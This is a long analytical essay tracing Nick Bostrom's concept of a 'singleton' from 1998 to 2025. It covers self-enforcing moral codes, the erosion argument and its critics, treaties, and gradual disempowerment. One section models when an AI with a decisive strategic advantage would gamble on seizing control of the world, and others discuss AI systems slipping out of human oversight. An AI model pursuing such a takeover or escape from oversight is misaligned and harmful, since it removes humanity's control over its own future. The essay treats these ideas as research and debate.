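Suppose that followers give a benefit b to anyone they take for a follower, and that a share p of all agents follow the code. Followers spot a non-follower with probability q. Following the code costs c, which covers the favours a follower has to do for others. If people meet at random, then on average

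a follower gets p × b − c

a non-follower gets p × b × (1 − q)

so joining pays when p × b × q > c. With b = 10 and c = 3, the results are:

| Share who follow the code | Follower gets | Non-follower gets, q = 0.6 | Non-follower gets, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | −0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Half | 2 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Three quarters | 4.5 | 3 | 5.6 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7.5 |

If followers catch 60% of non-followers, people are better off joining once more than half the population follows the code, and better off leaving when less than half does. The code therefore tends to end up with everybody following it or nobody, so its founders have to get past the halfway mark by conviction, force or some other means. They could start in one town, where people dealt mostly with other followers, but the code would still have to spread to the rest of the world.

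If followers catch only 25% of cheats, a person never does better by joining. Even when everyone else has joined, a cheat gets 7.5 and an honest follower gets 7. With these numbers, the code can enforce itself only if followers catch more than 30% of cheats. So a moral code, the least government-like of the seven forms, still needs surveillance.

If followers wrongly take one genuine follower in ten for a cheat, joining is worthwhile only when p × b × (q − 0.1) > c, and the threshold rises from half the population to 60%. If they misjudge three in ten, joining is never worthwhile.

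Bostrom also counted a code as a singleton only if it was prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society". A code that only forbade theft and murder would not stop an arms race or hold back fitness-maximizers. But a more demanding code has a higher cost to its followers, and in the example it stops being self-enforcing once that cost reaches 6. A code that does more of what a singleton is supposed to do is therefore harder to sustain, unless the extra demands also make followers more useful to one another.

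The mechanism also doesn't depend on the code being good. Suppose followers give one another nothing but do 10 units of harm to every outsider they catch. Joining is worthwhile under the same condition as before. Once everybody has joined, each person loses 3 and gets nothing back, and all would be better off without the code. But anyone who leaves on their own can expect to lose 6. Such a code could last for a very long time with no one in favour of it.

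### Who watches, and whom the code can't reach

People already keep track of strangers without a central authority. *Manifesto for the Reputation Society*, an article in *First Monday*, pointed to the ratings and shared judgments on sites such as eBay and Amazon, and argued that similar systems could be useful in "nearly every aspect of society". A buyer on eBay can avoid a dishonest seller she has never met because previous buyers left bad reviews. If people could judge strangers this way for every kind of conduct, q might be high enough for a code to hold.

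A state could also keep the scores. According to *The End of Privacy, Part 2*, a post on the philosophy and politics blog *In Due Course*, scoring people's pro-social behaviour could solve many collective action problems, but the state would control the scheme it discusses. State control would greatly change the kind of singleton this would be, because whoever keeps the scores can decide who counts as a follower and so who gets the benefits. If one office did that for the whole world, it would be the highest agency, and the moral code would be the law it administered.

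If nobody is in charge of the scores, nobody is responsible for repairing them. Suppose cheats learn to buy false reviews, and q falls from 0.6 to 0.25. Cheating then becomes worthwhile even when everybody else follows the code, so people stop following it. A government could spend money on better detection. Followers of a code could do so too, but only if the code already required it, and each of them would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

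The other weakness is that the threat of exclusion works only on those who deal with followers. An upload that trades only with its own copies loses nothing when followers shun it, since p is zero for it. Fitness-maximizers who copy themselves quickly are the agents Bostrom most wanted a singleton to control, and they might also be the ones who could most easily do without everyone else. Followers would need a plan to control them by force or by cutting off their supply of energy and computers.

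Two codes could also divide the world. If people mostly deal with neighbours who follow the same code, anyone who switches to the other would be worse off, like a single driver who changes to the other side of the road. Each code would then be self-enforcing in its own region, and there would be no singleton.

### Could a code collect taxes?

A code can require payment. Islam requires Muslims with enough wealth to give away part of it each year, usually 2.5% of their savings, and many do so where no official collects it. A code could also allocate territory by a simple rule, such as drawing lots or giving each family an equal plot.

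Rules like these work as long as the problem stays the same. In the earlier illustration of the erosion argument, the tax needed to hold back fitness-maximizers rose from 10% to more than 12% once some eudaemonic agents began to change sides. A code that sets the tax at 10% will then be too lenient, and its followers can't raise the rate together without some way of agreeing on a new one. Likewise, when two families sincerely believe that the code gives them the same field, somebody has to decide between them.

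Whoever wrote the code could foresee this and add an instruction to obey an assembly on taxes and a court on land. Its followers would then have a legislature and a judiciary, and the result would be a world republic whose citizens were unusually committed to the code.

The digital currency Bitcoin is a real example of rules that change without a legislature. Thousands of computers keep the same ledger and reject entries that break the rules, so cheating is usually a waste of money. Nobody is in charge, but users can change a rule if enough of them install new software. In 2017 they disagreed over a limit on how much the network could process, and one group adopted different rules and left with its own currency, Bitcoin Cash. That split did little harm to anyone else, but if the followers of a world code split over how to treat fast-copying minds, there would be two powers at the top.

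### Is it an agency?

Bostrom defined a singleton by its single decision-making *agency*, so it matters what counts as an agency. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have beliefs about the world, to have desires or preferences, and to be able to process these and act on them. They think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all qualify.

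A world republic would qualify as a singleton for the same reason that a government does. A church is a useful comparison for a moral code because it has one, but it also has councils or leaders who can decide what to do about something its founders never thought of.

People can behave alike without forming an agent. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, everybody in a park runs to the same shelter because it has started to rain. Each person's own wishes fully explain what the crowd does. Individual wishes also seem to explain the code in the numerical example, where each person follows it because doing so benefits them. List and Pettit would treat a group as an agent only if doing so helped to explain or predict what it did, and here it adds very little.

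Shared values run into a further problem, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. As an illustration, suppose that three cultures have converged on the same values and even on the same rule, which is to ban a new type of mind if it copies itself fast and has no consciousness. They differ only about the facts:

| | Does it copy fast? | Does it lack consciousness? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
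| Culture B | Yes | No | No |
| Culture C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each culture is consistent. But the majority thinks that the new mind copies fast, lacks consciousness, and should not be banned, even though the rule they all accept requires banning it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argued that every group with purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by being reasonable as a group, not just member by member. For example, the cultures could vote only on the facts and accept whatever followed from them. They would then ban the new mind, although two of the three would have voted against the ban. Without such a procedure, each will act on its own opinion, and A may attack the new minds while B trades with them.

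Bostrom put "agency" in quotation marks when he applied it to shared values, and wrote that he meant the word in a broad sense. He also wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic", and compared the independence of its inhabitants to that of people in a liberal democratic state.

The comparison with a liberal democracy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a singleton must be a hive mind, since a democracy's citizens are independent. It doesn't do much to explain how a moral code could be a singleton, because a democracy has a parliament to decide when its citizens disagree.

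Bostrom came closer to the difficulty in the 2004 chapter, where he wrote that a singleton is not a monolith, except in the "trivial sense" that it has some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. A code could count as a mechanism, since a rule that everyone should drive on the left solves a coordination problem without anybody having to decide again. But in the same passage he also expected a singleton to keep the capacity to step in later if a new development turned malignant. That requires noticing the development, judging it and choosing a response, which the three cultures would find hard even though they agreed on everything except the facts.

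### Which forms fit

| Form | On which list | How well it fits the 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | Both | Fits, if it can stop a region from leaving |
| World dictatorship | Both | Fits, if the regime is secure and can outlive the dictator |
| Superintelligent machine | Both | Fits best, at least within one star system |
| Transcending upload | 2005 | Fits, if its copies don't become rivals |
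| Stable alliance of leading powers | 2004 | Strains it, unless members can't leave or block decisions |
| Convergence on the same values | 2005 | Needs a looser sense of "agency" |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Both | Needs a looser sense of "agency" and perhaps of "control" |

Shared values and moral codes could count as a singleton if they came with a common procedure for making decisions. Without one, they count only if the definition drops the requirement for an agency and rests solely on the ability to solve global coordination problems. But then the claim that only a singleton can solve those problems is true by definition, and it no longer helps determine whether the world needs a government, a machine or just better treaties.

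## Objections to the erosion argument since 2006

In the erosion argument, fitness-maximizers win because they put everything into growth, while eudaemonic agents spend part of what they have on living well. But eudaemonic agents could work and invest as hard as the maximizers for a while and spend the proceeds later. Bostrom considered this possibility in his 2004 chapter, where he asked whether a free market might strike the right balance between enjoying wealth and investing it, and answered that theft, drifting values and free riding would interfere. Since then, some writers have argued that saving works better than he thought, and others that treaties or strong defences could take the place of a singleton.

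### Saving first and living well later

Assadi writes that the earliest version of the savings reply he knows of came from the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano elaborated it in 2013. According to this reply, a group whose way of life would lose in open competition can compete as hard as anyone in the short run, then turn to what it values once it is safe from its rivals.

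In the earlier numerical example, maximizers started with 1% of all resources and drew level after 963 periods, because the eudaemonic agents spent a tenth of their possible growth. If the eudaemonic agents save that tenth, both groups grow by 5%, and after n periods the eudaemonic share is

(99 × 1.05^n) / (99 × 1.05^n + 1 × 1.05^n) = 99%

however large n is. The spending they give up is small next to what they gain. Over 963 periods, agents who spent as they went would have used up, in total, about a ninth of what they owned at the end. The savers reach the same date with 99 times as much. A late start does little harm either. Agents who live well for fourteen periods, roughly one doubling, before they begin to save see their share slip from 99% to 98.9%, where it stays.

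These numbers leave out how long people must wait to enjoy the proceeds. If a period is a year, the wait is nearly a thousand years, and generations live and die in something like Bostrom's all-work world. If a period is an hour, the wait is forty days. So the rapid growth that made erosion look urgent in the case of uploads also makes saving bearable.

The case for saving is even stronger in space. Settlers who plan to live well eventually could send out probes about as fast as anyone else's, with an instruction to keep expanding until nothing within reach is left and then build something worth having. The instruction would add almost no weight. If it slowed a probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be five light years behind after a journey of five billion light years, and might lose one star as a result. The expansion of the universe also limits the race by carrying distant galaxies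 out of reach. Without that limit, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide who got nearly everything.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) generalised the idea in the context of AI. He supposed that whatever strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use a matching one and end up with about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later put to any use. The name comes from proofs that the first player in certain board games can't be at a disadvantage, because any winning strategy for the second player would be open to the first player too. Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument, without claiming that it was already true, and treated making it true as a goal for research.

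If the assumption also held for fitness-maximizers, every way of competing would be open to people who want a good life. Erosion would then happen only if those people started spending too early.

### Why the savers might still lose

Bostrom's point about theft is weaker here. He expected eudaemonic agents to do worse in a feud because they would be less productive, but savers are as productive as anybody and can afford the same defenses and weapons. Their one remaining weakness is that someone who cares about what a war would destroy is easier to blackmail than someone who cares only about territory.

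Drifting values are a much bigger problem. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that eudaemonic agents holding one thousandth of the group's resources turn into maximizers in each period and none turn back. If everybody saves, the eudaemonic share after n periods is 99% × 0.999^n, which falls to half after about 683 periods, compared with 963 when they spent a tenth of their growth and kept their values. The drift would also be hard to notice, because savers and maximizers behave the same way until the savers are supposed to stop saving, and by then most of the group's members could no longer want to stop.

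Choosing when to stop saving is also difficult. If half the savers decide that competition is over and start to enjoy themselves, while the other half wait another 963 periods, the second half will end up 99 times as rich as the first. Selection among savers favours whoever stops last, and an agent who never stops is a fitness-maximizer. Bostrom touched on this in 2004, when he wrote that some eudaemonic agents might survive a long struggle only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". The savings reply therefore works only if there is a date after which extra wealth no longer gives anyone power over anyone else. Perhaps the expansion of the universe will eventually provide such a date, but it is hard to see what would do so on Earth.

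Saving is also open to people with terrible aims. In 2013 Christiano had argued that the future would probably be good, since those who care most about it will do most to shape the next generation, and that their values, taken together, would be only modestly worse than his own. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested this with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track the shares of competing types:

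dx/dt = x × (f − F)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and F is the average rate across the population. Suppose patient people with good values start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for people who live for the present. After ten units of time, the patient people make up 60%. Crawford then added a group of fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want it to serve a master race or a single creed. They start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. The patient people's share now peaks at just over 20% after about eight units, then declines while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

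Crawford conceded that no fanatical movement is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever, and he gave an example in which such movements lose. Ten of them start with 9.5% each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. The patient people start with 5% and spread at a steady 1.5. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the patient people, but each group averages only 0.92 over a full round, so the patient people come out ahead. Fitness-maximizers likewise gain on everyone else only if their growth is better on average over the long run.

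He also doubted that thoughtful people would use what influence they had. People who worry about the distant future hesitate because they know how badly a drastic step could go and that their own values may be mistaken. A ruler who thinks only of their own lifetime may hesitate less, and can still found institutions that last for centuries.

I would put less weight on Crawford's invented rates than on the group he added. Deferred spending protects the values of whoever defers, so it could save a cruel vision of the future from erosion as easily as a kind one.

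Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about property rights on the Extropians list in 1998, raised other doubts in the comments under Christiano's post. Christiano had suggested that people who care less about the long run than an AI does would suffer only a one-time loss. Dai replied that this loss could still be much of the universe's potential value, if people would on reflection wish they had cared more. He added that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If the assumption was false, or too hard to make true, he thought it would make more sense to get far enough ahead to take over the world and prevent hostile AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to do so together. Either would bring the world close to a singleton.

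### Treaties and strong defences

Assadi asks instead what could stop competition from deciding the future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. It produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than the people they displaced. Nobody at the time could have organised a worldwide decision to keep hunting and gathering.

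According to Assadi, three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

Sensible rivals fail to coordinate partly because they can't bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60–40 and avoid the war, but the favoured country would then be stronger and might demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose the money if they break the treaty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more speculative idea, the "treaty bot", a machine that rivals build together to enforce their agreement even if they later regret it.

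But the rivals would have to trust the machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but would pass off other objects as warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a weapon. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid being fooled this way by reading one another's code, but Assadi doubts it. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as transparent to them as brains are to people.

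Rivals might also come to want less from one another. Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity raises the spoils of conflict but also makes people content with what they have, and that the second effect is stronger. As Assadi says, this relies on a fact about present human psychology. Competition would probably change that fact by favoring fitness-maximizers, which gain no less from their billionth star than from their first.

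Values might also converge, for instance if better research could settle the factual disputes behind many political quarrels. People can sometimes achieve an unlikely outcome by aiming for it. The research group Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a nearly ideal future with powered flight. Hardly any way of shaping metal produces an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection has also produced flight more than once, but it did so because wings help animals survive, and the erosion argument is about good things that may not help survival.

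If defence had a strong enough advantage over attack, a community could ignore its competitors and decide its own future without anyone having to agree on anything. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers were able to keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Better ships ended that protection, so a lasting defence has to survive improvements in technology. Assadi thinks the geometry of space might provide one, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another for good. He discusses the savings reply under defensive advantage because savers need somewhere safe to start spending.

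If a person believes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three safeguards, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

This is only a lower bound, because a safeguard might exist and go unused. A world government could decide to let competition continue, for example. Assadi gave no numbers of his own, but setting each of the three factors at one half gives 12.5%. For three equal factors to give less than 1%, each safeguard would need about a 79% chance of appearing even if the ones before it had failed. Assadi would also scale the result down for the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AI, before any of this can happen. If that chance is a fifth, 12.5% becomes 10%.

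The bound supports the modest conclusion that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. It applies to unchosen futures, which need not be bad, so it does not directly show how likely people are to lose what they value.

Assadi's analysis also counts against Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution. A secure world government or a very durable system of treaties might count as a singleton, but a world of independent powers, each safe behind its own defences, would not. Nobody can say now whether such a world is possible, because that depends on future weapons.

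Assadi doesn't recommend rushing into any of the three. He suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, which carries a risk of global tyranny. He also notes that people worry most about erosion if they think competition shapes history more than decisions do, but that this view gives them less reason to expect their own decisions to prevent it.

### Distance and durability

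A singleton that settles the stars must keep control of its distant colonies, a problem that walled-off independent powers don't have. In his 2002 outline, Bostrom wrote that enforcing property rights over cosmic distances "seems hard to do", but by 2004 he thought colonists with a built-in desire to obey would solve the problem.

Work on how long institutions could last has made that solution more plausible. Assadi draws on a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans. Human values change over time partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because books record values imperfectly. AI systems needn't die, and their owners could copy them, use error correction to preserve even very complicated values, and reset any system whose goals had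 drifted.

Error correction can make accidental changes to a colony's laws very unlikely. Suppose a colony stores its laws in three copies and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that two or more go wrong together is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority fails is about one in a hundred million. Distance doesn't matter, because each colony can carry its own copies and the machines to enforce them, and never has to wait for instructions from home.

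Preserving the words of a law is easier than preserving agreement about how to apply it. Colonies with identical laws could still disagree about the facts, like the three cultures that disagreed about a ban. They could discuss it if they were a few light years apart, but at thousands of light years each would have acted long before it heard from the others.

Any method that keeps a singleton's colonists loyal would also keep savers from changing their minds, and if no method works for millions of years, both plans fail. Drift therefore gives little reason to prefer a singleton to patience, at least in space. A defender of the singleton would have to rely on Bostrom's other two objections, theft and free riding, or argue that a central authority can check for drift better than scattered communities can.

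Even a very long-lived authority might not last long enough. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. Hanson has suggested that such a government might "rot" without competitors, as old firms and software systems do. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thought that decay could instead help a totalitarian world state survive. Without rivals, it could stagnate safely, and it is easier for rulers to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten them. If Hanson and Caplan are both right, a bad singleton might last longer than a good one, since a good one would have to allow experiments.

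### Competition between people and machines

Bostrom's scenarios needed uploads or something like them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that needs only ordinary companies and governments adopting better and better AI. It doesn't require any machine to seek power or any sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, who do the work, pay the taxes and make the art. When they wrote, labour's share of US national income had stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, the systems no longer depend on people, and most people lose their spending power.

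Competition then has much the same effect as in the erosion argument. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind firms that let AI make decisions faster. The process can also start before the technology is ready. If people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it, and firms stop paying for training, which makes the takeover more likely. Bostrom had made a similar point about eudaemonic countries that abandon their policies early because they expect to lose.

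Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two outcomes that resemble Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer while AI systems control a growing share of the economy, until almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to humans. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, which puts them closer to Bostrom's harsher judgment in 2004 than to his hesitation in 2002.

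The savings reply is weak against this version. It rests on the assumption that people with good values start out with most of the world's wealth and can grow it as fast as their rivals. Someone who lives on a wage has little to invest once the wage stops. Owners of AI companies have plenty, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these owners could stay in control of work that is too fast, too large and too complicated for humans to oversee. Dai had the same worry, that people can't use a strategy they don't understand.

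A singleton would help with only part of the problem. With no competitors, it could keep people in jobs and in charge without falling behind, but it would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and that AI could give such a state unprecedented influence over what they believe. A world state would also escape the outside pressure that sometimes forces a bad government to reform.

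Kulveit and colleagues accordingly call for ways to measure disempowerment, efforts to protect human influence, and a better understanding of how whole societies of people and machines behave, and they don't present centralisation as the answer in their summary of the problem. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Coordination may be harder than it looks, because the systems people would use to resist are changing too. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs while companies use their growing wealth to persuade it not to.

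*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the erosion argument together with a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power slowly declines. If progress stalled at machines that could do most jobs but not all, firms and states would still need some people, and those people would keep some bargaining power.

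This criticism applies less to Bostrom's version of the erosion argument, because once fast-copying minds exist, selection can continue among them even if nobody invents anything else. Assadi argues that a technological standstill would help selection, because technology now changes so quickly that a practice that is advantageous in one generation may be useless in the next, before it has spread everywhere. If progress stopped, the fittest ways of living would have as long as they needed to spread.

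## How the definition changed after 2006

In *The Future of Humanity*, a seven-page handbook entry, Bostrom (2009) defined a singleton as a world order with "only one independent agent" at the highest level. He had used the same phrase in 2002. The 2009 definition omits the two powers he gave singletons in 2005, to prevent threats to their supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory.

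Security became something a singleton might acquire later, rather than part of the definition. Bostrom wrote that new technologies for surveillance and law enforcement could perhaps make a singleton "immune to internal revolt". Under this wording, rebels can overthrow a singleton, and the world dictator who fears a coup counts as one again. Bostrom probably didn't mean to change the concept, since he referred readers to his 2005 note and had room for only a sentence of definition. He was more cautious about whether a singleton would arise, calling it "one possibility" when in 2005 he had thought it more likely than not.

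He published a longer chapter that year, also called *The Future of Humanity*, which he had circulated as a draft in 2007. It doesn't use the word "singleton", but it describes something very like one. Bostrom asked whether technology might stop advancing for good while human life was still recognisably human. Every country and underground movement would have to give up research and not resume it for tens of thousands of years. He suggested that a very stable political system might achieve this with surveillance and population control. Such a regime would fit the 2005 definition better than most of his own examples. But he also saw that surveillance or mind control on that scale might itself change human life beyond recognition, so setting up a regime to keep things as they were could defeat its own purpose.

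### The 2014 book

The word reached many more readers through *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI. There he required only that a singleton be some kind of agency able to "solve all major global coordination problems". It could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement, or even "an alien overlord".

In 2005 Bostrom described the ability to solve global coordination problems as the property all singletons shared, and listed the two powers alongside it. In 2014 that ability was the whole definition, so a singleton needed the powers only where solving the problems required them. A world body that could stop arms races but couldn't levy taxes might have counted as a singleton in 2005, depending on which part of the note one took as the definition. It doesn't count under the 2014 definition if holding back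 fitness-maximizers is a major coordination problem and requires a tax. Security, too, is needed only for some problems. An agency that will fall next year can still solve this year's problems, but it can't prevent erosion, which would resume once the agency was gone.

By the 2014 definition, a singleton must be able to solve major coordination problems, even if it has limited its own power. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could set "very strict limitations on its own exercise of power", for example by enforcing only certain treaty rules or libertarian principles. He had described something similar to the Extropians in 1998. Suppose a singleton may enforce only a treaty on nuclear weapons, and then an arms race in self-copying machines begins. If it can rewrite the treaty by itself, its limits last only as long as it wants them to. If it can't, it is unable to solve a major coordination problem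 and so isn't a singleton. A singleton can therefore promise restraint, but nobody can impose limits on it that would hold in an emergency.

The alien overlord is new, since in 2005 Bostrom mentioned aliens only as neighbours whose presence would stop a world government from being a singleton. If the aliens took charge, there would be a singleton, but the singleton hypothesis would not be true, because it holds that life from Earth will form a singleton, not merely live under one.

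The book's other wordings differ slightly. A reader's notes on *Superintelligence* give the definition as a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. The choice between "effective" and "independent" can change whether a world order counts as a singleton. If a power dominated the world but left Liechtenstein alone, Liechtenstein would make its own decisions and so be independent, and on a strict reading of the 2009 entry there would be no singleton. There would still be only one effective agency, because Liechtenstein couldn't affect anything the dominant power cared about.

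Bostrom used the word in another way when he asked how capable a civilisation has to be to secure its future. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, calls the answer the "Wise Singleton Sustainability Threshold". Roughly, a civilisation is above the threshold if it could go on to settle much of the universe, provided it was patient, took existential risks seriously and had no opponents. A singleton here is a political structure with enough internal coordination and no outside opponents, which is close to the definition Bostrom gave the mailing list in 1998.

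### Would the winner take over?

Although the examples in the book are broad, much of its discussion follows one route to a singleton, in which a project building AI gets so far ahead that it could completely dominate the world. Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage". He then considered whether the project would use that advantage. The United States, for example, was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949 and didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union.

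Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the human reasons for avoiding large gambles don't apply to machines. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a tenth more, but an AI might take such gambles without hesitation.

Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose a cautious ruler values resources by their square root, while an AI values every unit equally, and whoever gambles and loses ends up with nothing:

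| Prize for winning | Ruler gambles if the chance of winning is above | AI gambles if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth more | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 71% | 50% |
| A hundred times as much | 10% | 1% |

The AI is almost as careful as the ruler when the prize is small. The difference between them, as a ratio, is largest when a party with 1% of the world's resources could win all of them, which would create a singleton. The argument assumes that the AI wants something it can never have enough of. A machine with a modest goal, such as running one city's water supply, has little reason to gamble unless it thinks rivals will interfere.

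This reasoning is about singletons that someone creates by seizing power, and it has no bearing on a world republic or a moral code.

### Two reference pages

Readers who look the word up online may find a short entry by volunteers on LessWrong or the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. On the EA Forum, supporters of effective altruism discuss how to do the most good.

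LessWrong's *Singleton*, last updated in September 2020, keeps both powers from Bostrom's 2005 definition. Its singleton has "effective control over its domain" and prevents internal and external threats. The page drops his qualification that a singleton need control only the major features of its domain, though it adds that a singleton needn't manage everything directly. Its two examples are an AI that has rapidly improved its own intelligence and a world government armed with mind control and surveillance, with no democracy or moral code among them. It describes a singleton as potentially good or bad "like any technological advancement", as if it were an invention, whereas Bostrom had described a world order. It also allows that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power.

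The EA Forum entry leaves out both powers and instead requires that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". It mentions global democracy and global totalitarianism as possible forms of a singleton. Its sources for the requirement are *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord.

The two definitions therefore differ on basic cases. An AI that wiped out humanity would be a singleton under the LessWrong definition but not under the EA Forum's, which requires humanity to behave like an agent. A contented, well-organised world democracy would be a singleton under the EA Forum definition, but under LessWrong's it would also need the means to defeat anyone who threatened it.

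The nervous dictator helps to compare the definitions, and so does a secure world republic whose voters reverse its policies at every election, building a colony on Mars in one term and dismantling it in the next:

| Definition | Nervous dictator | Republic that keeps reversing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2005 | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes, while he lasts | Unclear, since it can solve problems but may not keep them solved |
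| LessWrong | No | Yes |
| EA Forum | Probably, if people obey him | Doubtful |

The EA Forum's test is about how humanity behaves, while the others are mostly about what an authority can do. This makes it easier to count a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, because humanity might behave like one agent if everyone followed a demanding code, even with nobody in charge. It makes it harder to count a world of cultures that share values but disagree about the facts, because they could easily act at cross purposes.

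### Global governance in place of the singleton

Bostrom returned to dangerous technology in 2019 with *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The word "singleton" occurs only once in the paper, in the reference list, where he cites his own note. In the text he wrote about "global governance" and a "unipolar world order".

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He gave the example of a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing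 terrible things, nothing reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom proposed two main remedies, very effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. The 2005 definition had put the equivalent of both into one agency. The need to separate them is clear if one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would destroy a city given an easy way to do it. A world government could abolish war and settle every dispute between regions but still lose its cities to these people. It would be a singleton by the 2014 definition, because they don't want what everyone else wants and so don't pose a coordination problem, but not by the 2005 definition, because it couldn't prevent threats from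 inside. Bostrom thought that to stop such attacks, states might need to watch everyone all the time, perhaps through a device with cameras and microphones worn around the neck. He estimated that this would cost $140 a year per person, less than 1% of world output.

The governance Bostrom asked for is narrower than a singleton, because it would have to handle only the coordination problems that could devastate civilisation. An institution that could suppress biological weapons but had no authority over space settlement would be enough for the 2019 argument, but it would not be a singleton, because it could not solve "all major" coordination problems.

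Fewer forms of singleton also remain. Bostrom wrote that global governance might rest on strong multilateral institutions or on the dominance of one superpower. For the hypothesis, he wrote, it would be sufficient for a superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. Its dominance would presumably already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance.

Shared values, which counted as a possible singleton in 2005, became a separate and rather weak remedy called "preference modification". Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed is between one and ten thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, the range spans four factors of ten. Halving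 the number of willing people reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3/4, or about 7.5%.

### Many owners and no ruler

The word "singleton" doesn't occur in Bostrom (2025), *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, although the paper is about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suggested letting people, funds and governments anywhere buy shares in the companies developing it, under rules set by the host country. One reason he gave was the danger of "extreme concentrations of power", which he thought more likely if a government nationalised AGI development.

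Bostrom measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned the whole project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He guessed that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide was 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is therefore a little less concentrated by this measure, but still very unequal. The coefficient also doesn't measure control. In a footnote, he reported that three asset managers hold about a quarter of the votes in America's five hundred largest listed companies.

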